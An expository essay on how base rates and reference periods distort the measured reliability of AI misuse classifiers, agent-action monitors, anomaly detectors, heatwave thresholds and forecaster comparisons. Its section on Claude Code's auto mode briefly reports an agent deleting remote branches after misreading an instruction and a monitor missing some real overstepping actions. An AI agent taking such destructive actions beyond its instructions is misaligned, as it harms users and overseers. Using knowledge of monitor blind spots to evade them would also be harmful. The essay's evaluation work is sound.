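AI companies use classifiers to look for misuse among many mostly harmless requests, so even a tiny false-positive rate can be too high. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from its chatbot Claude. That is only 19 conversations, so the figure is uncertain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries during a month of live traffic.

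The effect on precision depends on how common harmful requests are. If a classifier caught 90% of them, the two rates would give:

| Harmful requests | Precision at 0.38% | Precision at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The newer system is a large improvement in every row. But if harmful requests fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, its precision would be lower than the old system's was at 1 in 1,000.

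Rare events are hard even to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. If they made up 0.1% of all conversations, a classifier that caught 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 0.19% of all conversations, nearly twice the true share.

Wrong labels in a benchmark can also distort estimates of a monitor's precision. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that most of its guard model's apparent misses were labeling mistakes. Correcting the labels cut the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, but its false-positive rate only from 4.3% to 3.2%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, those rates imply a precision of about 2% before the correction and about 3% after it.

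Anthropic also monitors its own coding agent, Claude Code, with an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of a human. Anthropic reports that people approve 93% of permission requests, and that in past incidents the agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction. According to Anthropic figures reproduced by gu-log (2026), the first stage of the screening wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The full system wrongly flagged 0.4%, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

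Two stages help because the first one raises the base rate for the second. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 1 in 90 of the actions the first stage passes on would be harmful, which is a precision of about 1%. The second stage would raise precision to about 17%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the full system's precision would be 2%.

There is much less evidence on misses than on false alarms. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only faults that somebody noticed. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but synthetic cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

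In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of real sessions. The new default also changed who uses the feature and for what, so the error rates and base rate measured before August may no longer apply.

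## Anomaly detectors that rely on an old definition of normal

Confirmed labels are scarce and arrive late, so many monitors don't use them. An *anomaly detector* learns what normal data look like during a reference period, then flags later cases that differ too much. Engineers use them on servers, satellites and factory machines, and an AI company could use one to flag accounts that suddenly send its chatbot far more requests than usual. The detector needs no examples of faults or attacks, but its alarms are reliable only if its definition of normal is accurate.

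The simplest version measures the mean and standard deviation of a reading during the reference period and sets the alarm two standard deviations above the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of them exceed this threshold when nothing is wrong. If the mean later rises by $\delta$ standard deviations and the threshold stays where it was, the share is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1-\Phi(2-\delta)$$

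where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The last column of this table adds a fault that raises the reading by two standard deviations:

| Change in the normal mean | Normal readings flagged | Faulty readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| +1 | 15.9% | 84% |
| +2 | 50% | 98% |

With 1,000 normal readings a day, a rise of one standard deviation in the mean increases daily false alarms from 23 to 159. A fall of the same size is easier to overlook because alarms become rarer, even though the detector misses 84% of these faults instead of 50%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by a quarter, the old threshold produces 55 false alarms a day.

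Two teams that use different reference periods can also find different trends in the same data. A further rise of half a standard deviation raises the alarm rate by 4.4 percentage points if the reference is current, but by 9.2 points if the reference is already half a standard deviation out of date. Dunn and Morice (2022), in *On the effect of reference periods on trends*, discuss the same problem in climate indices that count the days above a temperature percentile.

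### Extra alarms without any drift

Even if the distribution stays the same, new data exceed a threshold more often than the data used to set it. Suppose a detector's threshold is the highest of 30 independent reference values. None of those values can exceed it, but a new value from the same distribution has a 1 in 31 chance (3.2%) of exceeding it, because it is equally likely to take any rank among the 31. The effect is smaller for less extreme thresholds. If the threshold lies halfway between the third- and fourth-highest values, 10% of the reference values exceed it, compared with about 11% of new ones.

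The climate scientists Xuebin Zhang, Gabriele Hegerl and colleagues (2005) described this fault in *Avoiding inhomogeneity in percentile-based indices of temperature extremes*. In simulations of an unchanging climate, the frequency of extreme days jumped at the beginning and end of the reference period. Someone studying a real record could mistake such a jump for climate change. Their correction treats each reference year as if it were outside the period:

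1. Remove one year from the 30.
2. Copy one of the remaining 29 years, so that the set again contains 30.
3. Calculate the threshold from this set, and count how often the removed year exceeds it.
4. Repeat with each of the other 28 years as the copy, and average the 29 results.
5. Do the same for every year in the reference period.

In the example where the threshold is the highest of the 30 reference values, leaving each value out of its own threshold means comparing it with the highest of the other 29. One of the 30 exceeds that threshold, so the rate inside the reference period becomes 3.3%, almost the same as the 3.2% outside. This works because the only fault is that each value helps to set its own threshold. Leaving data out did not help Risbey and colleagues with their climate forecasts, because the models' biases had changed between periods.

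Sippel, Zscheischler and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying changes in climate variability and extremes*, found a similar fault in thresholds based on standard deviations. They generated 10,000 series of 60 independent values from one normal distribution. For each series, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the first 30 values and used them to standardize all 60. Values more than two standard deviations above the mean made up 2.0% of the first half and 2.9% of the second, an increase of 48% even though the distribution had not changed. Above three standard deviations, the rate in the second half was 3.1 per thousand, more than double the true rate of 1.3.

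The size of the effect follows from the errors in the two estimates. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation estimated from $n$ = 30 values, and let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation. A new value $X$ is independent of the estimated mean, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(X-\hat\mu) = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A reference value pulls the estimated mean towards itself, so for those values the variance is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$. The estimated standard deviation is also sometimes too small and sometimes too large. Underestimates add more false alarms than overestimates remove. Dividing by $\hat\sigma$ therefore turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails:

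$$\frac{X-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma} \sim \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}\;t_{n-1}$$

For $n$ = 30, the chance of exceeding 2 is the chance that a t-variable with 29 degrees of freedom exceeds 2/1.017, or 1.97, which is 2.9%. Inside the reference period, an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation that divides it. The standardized value is then distributed as

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{t_{n-2}}{\sqrt{n-2+t_{n-2}^2}}$$

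It exceeds 2 when a t-variable with 28 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.16, which has a probability of 2.0%. The same formulas give the rates for other lengths:

| Values in the reference period | Share above 2 inside it | Share above 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The second formula can never exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 2.85 for ten values. A detector with a ten-day reference period and a threshold of three standard deviations therefore can't flag any of those ten days, however extreme a day's value is.

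Suppose an AI company gives each of 10,000 accounts its own baseline from 30 days of use and sets the alarm threshold at 2 estimated standard deviations. If the daily counts behave like Sippel and colleagues' simulated values, a test on the same 30 days will produce about 198 alarms a day, but the live system will produce about 294. The company could wrongly conclude that its users had changed their behavior. Raising the live threshold to 2.12 would restore the intended alarm rate of 2.3%. A threshold of 3 would have to rise to 3.32.

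These corrections assume independent values. Correlation between successive days makes the excess larger, because 30 correlated days contain less information than 30 independent ones. Sippel and colleagues found in simulations that a rising mean reduced the relative error in the number of high extremes, and a falling mean increased it. They also derived a correction for data with a trend, but it requires an estimate of how much the mean has moved.

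The fault affected conclusions about the real climate. An earlier study had found that yearly temperatures, measured relative to local variability, varied 16% more in 1981–1996 than in 1963–1980. Sippel and colleagues found a 12.9% increase in another dataset, but after correction the increase was only about 6% and no longer statistically significant. Hot summer months across the northern hemisphere still increased after the correction, though more slowly and smoothly.

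### When is a warm sea a heatwave?

Even a threshold without sampling error needs a reference period, and ocean scientists disagree about whether that period should move. A marine heatwave is commonly defined as a spell of at least five days when the sea surface is warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. The percentile usually comes from a fixed period, such as 1982–2011. In *Baseline matters*, Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues checked the first 100 Google Scholar results for marine heatwaves and found that 96 used only a fixed baseline.

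Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, argued that a fixed baseline would eventually put much of the ocean in a "perpetual heatwave". An official US report had already found that the Gulf of Maine was in a heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. A fisheries manager could have taken this to mean a rapid series of short heatwaves, because the figure did not separate them from steady warming of more than 0.3 °C per decade. Fishers can stop work during a brief heatwave, but long-term warming may force them to move to new grounds and buy new equipment. Amaya and colleagues also feared that people would stop taking the warnings seriously. They wanted to reserve the word "heatwave" for temperatures that are extreme relative to a recent, moving baseline.

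*Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* (2023), a reply in *Nature*, defended the fixed baseline because it reflects the growing damage to marine life. The reply argued that a moving baseline could create the false impression that extremes and their effects will hardly change. The biological argument is strong for animals that die above a certain temperature, since gradual warming doesn't protect them unless they adapt. Smith and colleagues, who include both Amaya and defenders of the fixed baseline, show that reports of mass deaths and lost habitats have increased over time, as have fixed-baseline heatwaves. The match is only qualitative, and closer observation may account for some of the increase in reports. A moving baseline could better describe the risk to species that reproduce quickly and may adapt to gradual warming.

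Smith and colleagues also compared the baselines on thousands of artificial temperature series that warmed by 3 °C over 200 years. They counted the days above the 90th percentile:

- With a fixed baseline, the share was 10% in the reference period and later approached 100%.
- With a baseline made of the previous 30 years, it rose from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100.
- When they first removed the true warming trend from the data, it stayed at 10%.

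With the moving baseline, the share of days above the threshold never fell to 10% because the baseline lagged behind the warming, as trailing averages of base rates do. If the sea warms by 0.02 standard deviations a year, the average of the previous 30 years lags by 15.5 years and is 0.31 standard deviations too cold, so about 16% of days exceed the threshold. Removing the trend avoids this lag, but only if the trend is right. When Smith and colleagues removed a straight-line trend from warming that had accelerated, they got spurious changes in the number of heatwaves.

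A moving percentile can also hide growing variability. In another set of simulations, temperature swings doubled in size between 1900 and 2100. The share of heatwave days hardly changed under the moving baseline, because the threshold rose along with the swings. But the heatwaves became more intense, so someone who measured only their frequency would have missed the change.

Much of the dispute is about which measure should be called a "heatwave", since both sides see uses for both. Amaya and colleagues proposed calling the combined effect of warming and heatwaves "total heat exposure", and compared warming to sea-level rise and heatwaves to storm surges. The US report on New England's waters was due to adopt a moving baseline for heatwaves in 2023 while still publishing temperatures relative to the fixed one. Smith and colleagues recommend considering several baselines to give decision-makers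 best and worst cases. They also suggest higher fixed thresholds, which take longer to produce a constant alarm.

Smith and colleagues warn that a fixed baseline can also make heatwave forecasts look more skillful than they are, as old reference periods did for seasonal temperature forecasts.

### A rolling baseline that learns a fault

Machine monitors face the same choice. Suppose a worn bearing makes a motor vibrate slightly more each day, by 0.02 standard deviations. One detector compares each reading with the healthy motor's average, and another with the average of the previous 30 days. Both raise an alarm at two standard deviations. Ignoring small errors in the estimates, these are the chances of an alarm on a given day:

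| Days since the wear began | Rise in vibration | Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 1 | 15.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 50% | 4.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 4.6% |

The rolling average is always 15.5 days behind, so on average the reading is never more than 0.31 standard deviations above it, and the detector treats the fault as normal. If engineers replace the bearing on day 200, the rolling average is then far too high for the repaired motor. A sudden new fault that raised vibration by four standard deviations the next day would set off an alarm only about 5% of the time.

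But the same detector would correctly ignore a harmless slow change, such as a sensor that reads slightly higher as it ages. From this one reading, the detector can't distinguish the aging sensor from the worn bearing. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a related problem, "drift-anomaly ambiguity," in which the data mix old and new patterns while normal behavior is changing, so a detector can't easily tell whether an odd stretch is a fault or part of the change. Pausing updates during an alarm doesn't solve this either, because a permanent but harmless change would keep the alarm on indefinitely.

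It therefore makes sense to run both a rolling baseline, which finds sudden faults, and a fixed limit, which catches slow ones. Engineers can reset the fixed limit after a known change, such as a new sensor, and record the date and reason. The fixed limit matters most when the damage depends on the total level. If a chatbot's share of harmful replies rises tenfold, the harm is just as great whether the rise took a day or a year, but only the sudden rise would stand out against a rolling baseline.

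### Do self-updating detectors work better?

The largest recent comparison favored detectors that stayed fixed. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 detectors on 17 collections of real data, including heart recordings and data from servers, spacecraft and industrial equipment. All the detectors could learn from an initial stretch of each series, after which 19 kept their settings and 10 continued to update. The paper scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between correct alarms and missed anomalies across all thresholds.

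On average, the frozen detectors scored 64% higher than the updating ones, and still 47% higher when the researchers halved the training data. Parrino and colleagues also picked out the 75 series whose data changed most over time. Updating detectors generally lost less accuracy on these than frozen detectors did. The gap between the four best detectors of each kind almost disappeared for sudden, periodic and irregular changes, and halved for continuous drift. Even so, most of the best detectors on these series were frozen.

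This doesn't show that updating is harmful, because the two groups used different kinds of models. Many of the frozen detectors were neural networks that could detect an unusual sequence, while most of the updating detectors were simple methods designed to find isolated odd values. On series that contained only isolated anomalies, the four best detectors in each group did not differ significantly. A fair test of updating would run the same model with and without updates.

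The study's closest comparison gave mixed results. Parrino and colleagues reran the 19 frozen detectors with access to each whole series, including future data. Isolation Forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, did worse when frozen, and the researchers attribute such losses to an outdated picture of normal. Nearest-neighbor methods did better when frozen, because repeated anomalies in the full series resembled one another and so looked less unusual. Since no live system can see future data, this comparison can't show how much real updates would help.

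The study also does not account for outdated alarm thresholds. Its measure depends only on how a detector ranks the readings within a series. If every reading after the initial stretch is one standard deviation higher, the ranking and the score stay the same, but a fixed threshold that used to flag 2.3% of normal readings would now flag 15.9%. To estimate how many false alarms staff will face, an evaluator has to choose the threshold on the early data and count alarms on the later data.

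Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MORA*, measured how far four common benchmarks drift between their training and test data. They used the population stability index, which compares the share of data in each range of values before and after. Values above 0.25 conventionally count as large. If a normal distribution keeps its spread and its mean moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, the index is about $\delta^2$, which makes it possible to translate the results into a shift and a false-alarm rate:

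| Benchmark | Stability index | Equivalent shift in the mean | Normal data above an old two-standard-deviation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD (application) | 0.167 | 0.41 | 6% |
| ESA (satellite) | 0.402 | 0.63 | 9% |
| SMD (servers) | 0.503 | 0.71 | 10% |
| Exathlon (computing cluster) | 3.385 | 1.84 | 44% |

The last two columns are rough because the index averages over many variables, the data may have changed in other ways, and anomalies in the test data can also raise the index. But the columns suggest that drift in these benchmarks is large enough to affect a fixed detector badly.

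Mou and colleagues' own detector, MORA, tries to separate drift from anomalies by looking further back. It learns to reconstruct a short stretch of data, once from that stretch alone and once with a longer history. Let $S_{\text{short}}$ and $S_{\text{long}}$ be the two reconstruction errors. The anomaly score is

$$S = S_{\text{short}} - \gamma\max(S_{\text{short}}-S_{\text{long}},\,0)$$

where $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model chooses for each case. If the errors are 0.9 and 0.3 and the weight is 0.5, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, because the longer history partly explains the odd stretch. If the longer history makes the reconstruction worse, the score stays at 0.9. The paper reports that the method copes well with drift on all four benchmarks and still detects real anomalies.

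MORA doesn't update after training, so it avoids wrong updates that "may absorb anomalies into normality", as Mou and colleagues put it. But a slowly failing bearing also produces a smooth, coherent change, and a longer history might explain that change as well as it explains harmless drift. Since the history can only lower the score, it can't reveal a slow fault that the short stretch misses. A test on gradual faults would show whether this matters in practice.

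The paper's results also support Hamill and Juras's advice to check what a no-skill system scores. Mou and colleagues included a detector that assigns random scores. On one of their three measures, it got between 74 and 88 out of 100 on the four benchmarks and beat a method published in 2026 on the satellite data, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence that a detector works. On a stricter measure, the random detector got 9 on the server data, but Isolation Forest got only 6.

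### Labels from an earlier normal

A benchmark can itself contain an old definition of normal. Suppose its developers studied accounts that sent an average of 60 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, and labeled everything above 100 as abnormal. Some years later the average is 80, because ordinary users have started using AI agents. The developers add new data but keep the old rule, which now labels 15.9% of ordinary traffic as abnormal.

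A detector that has learned the new normal sets its threshold at 120 and flags 2.3% of the same traffic. All its alarms count as correct, but it appears to miss 86% of the anomalies, and its F1 score is 0.25. A detector that still uses the old threshold of 100 gets a perfect score, so the benchmark would rank it above the one that adapted.

Labels based on confirmed harm avoid this problem, because a broken motor or a stolen account is a real case whatever the average reading was at the time. When labels come from a statistical rule, developers should publish the reference period the rule uses. They could also score each detector against both the original rule and one recalculated for the new data, as ocean scientists do when they report heatwaves against two baselines.

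## Separating a change in skill from a change in the world

Suppose a forecaster's average squared error is always 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. In the first year, half of the questions are easy, so its overall average is 0.15. In the second year, 80% are easy, and the overall average falls to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09. The forecaster looks 40% better, although it has not improved on either kind of question.

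### Reweighting to one mix of cases

*Standardization* removes this effect by giving both years the same mix. If $BS_k$ is the score on questions of type $k$, and $w_k$ is a fixed weight that the evaluator assigns to that type, then

$$\text{standardized score} = \sum_k w_k\,BS_k$$

The second year's score returns to 0.15 when each type has a weight of one half. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

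The evaluator should assign each question a type before the outcome is known, using a rule that doesn't depend on the system under test. If "hard" meant that the forecaster gave a probability between 20% and 80%, a more confident new version would change some questions' labels from "hard" to "easy". The question's source or market price would be a better basis for the rule.

Difficulty within each type also has to stay the same. If the forecaster knows nothing about the hard questions except their base rate, a fall in that rate from 50% to 30% improves the standardized score from 0.15 to 0.13 without any gain in skill. Narrower types reduce this problem but contain fewer questions each.

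Reweighting also reduces precision. If the second year has 100 questions, the 20 hard ones carry half the weight. If scores vary equally within both types, the standardized average is only as precise as a plain average of 64 questions.

The choice of weights can determine whether the average error improves or worsens. If the error on easy questions improves from 0.05 to 0.04 while the error on hard ones worsens from 0.25 to 0.27, the average worsens from 0.150 to 0.155 with equal weights, but improves from 0.090 to 0.086 with 80% of the weight on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. The score for each type is therefore worth publishing as well.

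### Scoring two systems on the same cases

Standardization corrects only for differences that the evaluator has recorded. A *paired comparison* also deals with unrecorded ones. Two systems forecast the same questions on the same day, and the evaluator averages the differences in squared error:

$$d_i = (c_i-y_i)^2-(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast of the system under test and $c_i$ is the control's forecast, so a positive average means the system did better. An unpredictable question raises both errors, so most of the increase cancels.

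Scoring both systems on the same questions makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose two systems' squared errors each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and have a correlation of 0.9 on shared questions. If each system answers its own set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.018. If they share the 400 questions, it is 0.0056. A true lead of 0.02 would be about one standard error with separate questions and between three and four with shared ones. The climate scientist Timothy DelSole warns in slides that familiar tests ignore this correlation and so wrongly dismiss real differences in skill. Some improvements to climate models may have gone unnoticed as a result.

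A paired comparison shows which of two systems is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. A lead of 0.02 could mean errors of 0.10 and 0.12 or of 0.20 and 0.22. As in the contests between bots and professionals, the lead also stays the same if both sides change equally, and it shrinks when nearly every outcome is obvious. An evaluator who compares leads from different years should therefore standardize them too.

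To measure change over time, an evaluator can keep an old version of the system running as a control, but the old version's knowledge becomes outdated, as with ForecastBench's older models. A system whose skill hasn't changed will then appear to have improved relative to the control. A simple rule, such as forecasting the base rate of the past six months, is a useful second control because it has no knowledge that can become outdated, though its errors will be less correlated with the system's.

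### A lead that changes over time

An average over a long period can hide a change in which forecaster is better. Rossi (2021) gives an example in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, using forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. In monthly data beginning in 1973, a forecast of no change has a mean squared error of 0.0245, compared with 0.0249 for a forecast based on interest rates. Ordinary tests find no significant difference between the two. Yet the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s and lost its advantage afterwards.

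Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the *fluctuation test* for such cases. Its input is the series of paired differences in time order. The evaluator moves a window of $m$ questions along the record and calculates for each position

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{window}} d_j$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for correlation between neighboring ones. The test rejects equal performance if the largest value of $|F_t|$ exceeds a critical value. When the window covers half of the record, this is about 2.8 at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96, because the evaluator has searched many windows for the most extreme one. Shorter windows need a higher value.

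Suppose a system leads by an average of 0.02 for 600 questions and then trails by an average of 0.02 for another 600, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The overall average is zero, but in a window that covers only the first half, $F_t$ is 0.02 × √600/0.15, or about 3.3, so the test detects a difference.

The main assumption is that differences far apart in time are only weakly related and that their variance settles to a stable value. A crossing also doesn't prove that anything changed, because a system with a constant lead would produce one too. Rossi describes a companion method for sudden changes, the *one-time reversal test*, which tries every possible date in the middle 70% of the record. An earlier draft, *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009), splits this kind of test into two statistics, one for the average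 lead, with a 5% limit of 3.84, and one for a change in the lead, with a limit of 8.85. If only the statistic for the average exceeds its limit, one system has been consistently better. In the example above, the statistic for the average is 0 and the statistic for the change is 21.

The limit of 8.85 is high because the date of the change is unknown. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular model update mattered can test only the date of that update, which lowers the limit to 3.84. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest replacing both of Giacomini and Rossi's tests with simpler ones that check only for changes in the average difference.

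Rolling windows can also check a single forecaster, which gives some of the information about absolute performance that a paired comparison lacks. Rossi tests whether the errors in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts averaged zero and were unrelated to the forecasts themselves. The forecasts pass easily over the whole record (p = 0.81), because those that were too low in the 1970s offset later ones that were too high, but they fail the rolling version of the test. An AI forecaster could likewise be too confident one year and too cautious the next, yet look well calibrated over both years combined.

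### Counting wins

A simpler method uses only which forecast came closer each time. In DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, a line moves up one step when forecaster A is closer to the outcome and down one step when B is. After $N$ comparisons, $K$ of them won by A, the line stands at

$$d_N = K-(N-K) = 2K-N$$

If $N$ comparisons are like independent tosses of a fair coin, the line ends within about $\pm1.96\sqrt N$ of zero 95% of the time. The evaluator rejects equal skill if the line ends outside that range. With 60 comparisons, rejecting equal skill takes at least 39 wins by an exact calculation.

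A change in the line's slope shows when one model began to do better or worse against another. DelSole and Tippett compared forecasts of Pacific temperatures from the American climate model CFSv2 with those of other models. Around 2000 the slope changed clearly, and CFSv2 began to lose to all of them. Other scientists had traced the problem to satellite data added in October 1998 to the system that prepares the model's starting conditions. Since all the models were forecasting the same ocean, a less predictable ocean could not by itself explain why CFSv2 fell behind.

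The test's main assumption is that results are independent, and climate forecasts violate it. DelSole and Tippett found that errors were still correlated after 12 months, and that different corrections led to different conclusions. They recommend using the uncorrected test and stating clearly that it tests whether the results behave like independent coin tosses. A line outside the range can therefore reflect a real difference in skill, a run of correlated results, or both.

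On yes/no questions, counting wins can also favor the worse forecaster. Suppose events happen 10% of the time, forecaster A always answers 1%, and forecaster B always answers 10%. A is closer whenever the event doesn't happen, so it wins 90 of 100 questions and the line reaches +80, far above the limit of 20. But B has the better expected Brier score, 0.090 compared with A's 0.098. If the base rate then rose to 60%, B would start winning most questions although neither forecaster had changed.

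DelSole and Tippett allow each comparison to cover several forecasts, which can get around this problem. An evaluator can compare two forecasters' average Brier scores for each month and count the months each one wins. Over 24 months, a forecaster would need 18 wins. Counting wins ignores their size, so it can miss a modest lead.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Evaluators often check a leaderboard every week and announce a result when it becomes significant. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. Someone who runs a test at the 5% level 20 times on a growing record has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

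Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, solve this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in time. The evaluator enters both forecasts and the outcome for each question, in order, and can stop as soon as the interval excludes zero or continue and check again later.

An equivalent method keeps a running measure of the evidence that the system is better. For Brier scores, one version is

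$$E_n = \exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n d_i-\psi(\lambda)\,V_n\right),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\frac{-\ln(1-2\lambda)-2\lambda}{4}$$

Here $V_n$ is the sum of the squared distances between each difference and the average of the earlier ones, and $\lambda$ is a number below 0.5 that the evaluator chooses in advance. If the system isn't better on average, $E_n$ has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. A second measure with the signs reversed tests whether the control is better, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

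With a lead of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.15 and $\lambda$ = 0.25, the evidence typically passes 40 after about 940 questions. An ordinary test at a date fixed in advance would typically need about 220. Being able to stop at any time therefore takes more than four times as many questions here, partly because the method must allow for differences as large as 1.

In exchange, it makes very few assumptions. Scores must be bounded, but the base rate and the forecasters' skill can change in any way. Choe and Ramdas tested it on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Probabilities implied by betting odds beat those of the website FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score. The lead was so small that establishing it took about 10,000 games.

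The basic method also requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast. Many AI benchmarks have hundreds of questions open at once, so they need a more conservative version, and Choe and Ramdas say that a powerful one is still difficult to find. The average also covers everything since the start, so if a system leads by 0.02 for two years and then trails by 0.02, the average takes another two years to reach zero. To judge a model update, an evaluator should start a new sequence on the day of the update.

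### Questions that depend on the same event

All of these methods can overstate the evidence when questions are related. Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm a certain type of mpox infection by the end of 2024. The answers all depended partly on how widely the disease spread, so the 15 questions provide less evidence about skill than 15 unrelated ones would.

If $n$ questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have correlation $\rho$, the *effective sample size* is

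$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 600 questions in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective sample size is 316. The relevant correlation is between the score differences, not between the outcomes. If both systems give the same forecasts on the mpox questions, every score difference on them is zero, however the questions resolve.

Metaculus deals with the problem by giving related questions less weight. In a group of $N$ logically linked questions, each gets a weight of $\log_2(N+1)/(N+1)$, so three questions count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of 0.5 in the group of three but only 0.16 in the group of 64, so the weights are a rough convention rather than a measurement. They can still matter a lot. One bot rose from 13th to 6th place, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms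 counted for less.

*Cluster resampling* estimates the effect from the data instead:

1. Put all questions that depend on the same event into one group.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the questions in each group together.
3. Calculate the average score difference in the new sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

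Suppose there are eight events with five questions each, and the difference is the same for all five questions about an event. The eight differences are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0, −0.02 and −0.04, so the average is 0.03. These are the approximate results:

| Unit drawn at random | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 single questions | 0.007 | 0.016 to 0.044 |
| 8 whole events | 0.016 | −0.002 to 0.062 |

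Drawing single questions makes the lead look secure because it treats each event as five independent pieces of evidence. The interval from drawing whole events shows that the lead could be due to chance. With only eight events, even that interval is too narrow, and a t-test on the eight event averages gives −0.011 to 0.071.

When results are related over time, as in a long war or a wave of fraud, the evaluator can draw blocks of consecutive months instead. The blocks should be longer than the typical disturbance, but a two-year record may then contain only a few.

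### A two-year evaluation from start to finish

The following evaluation is simulated from known rules, so we can check its conclusion against the truth. A forecaster answers 50 questions a month for two years. Routine questions resolve "yes" 10% of the time throughout. Contested questions resolve "yes" 50% of the time in the first year and 40% in the second. The share of routine questions rises from 50% to 80%.

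The forecaster never changes. It uses only the current base rates and the familiar sign that appears before 75% of events and 25% of non-events. The control is an old copy that misreads the sign in 10% of cases in the first year and 20% in the second, as its knowledge becomes outdated. Both systems apply Bayes' theorem correctly. The scores below are expected values, so chance does not obscure the steps.

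On the first day of each month, the evaluator stores both systems' forecasts with the date, the question's type and the event it depends on. All outcomes are known by the end of the month. The reference forecast for each question type is the average of that type's base rates over the previous six months, so it uses only data from before the forecast date. When the base rate for contested questions drops to 40%, the reference forecast takes six months to reach the new rate.

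The evaluator then scores each type separately:

| | Routine, year 1 | Routine, year 2 | Contested, year 1 | Contested, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 480 | 300 | 120 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.182 |
| Control's Brier score | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| Forecaster's skill against the trailing rate | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Control's skill against the trailing rate | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

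Next come the totals, standardized to equal weights for the two types:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's plain average | 0.134 | 0.101 |
| Forecaster's standardized score | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Control's standardized score | 0.147 | 0.153 |
| Forecaster's standardized lead | 0.013 | 0.022 |

The plain average improves by a quarter, but nearly all of that comes from the larger share of routine questions. Standardization can't remove the remaining improvement of 0.003, which comes from the lower base rate among contested questions.

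The forecaster's lead over the control has grown by 0.009, with a standard error of 0.0127 and a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.034. The standard error would be 0.0092 if all questions were independent, but they come in groups of four that depend on the same event, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. With real data, the evaluator would estimate the standard error by resampling the groups. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second year's 120 contested questions, which carry half of that year's weight. The evaluator chose the end date in advance, so an ordinary interval is valid.

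The headline score improved because the questions got easier, and the evaluation can't show whether the forecaster's lead changed. The lead would have had to move by about 0.036, almost three times its size in the first year, for the evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

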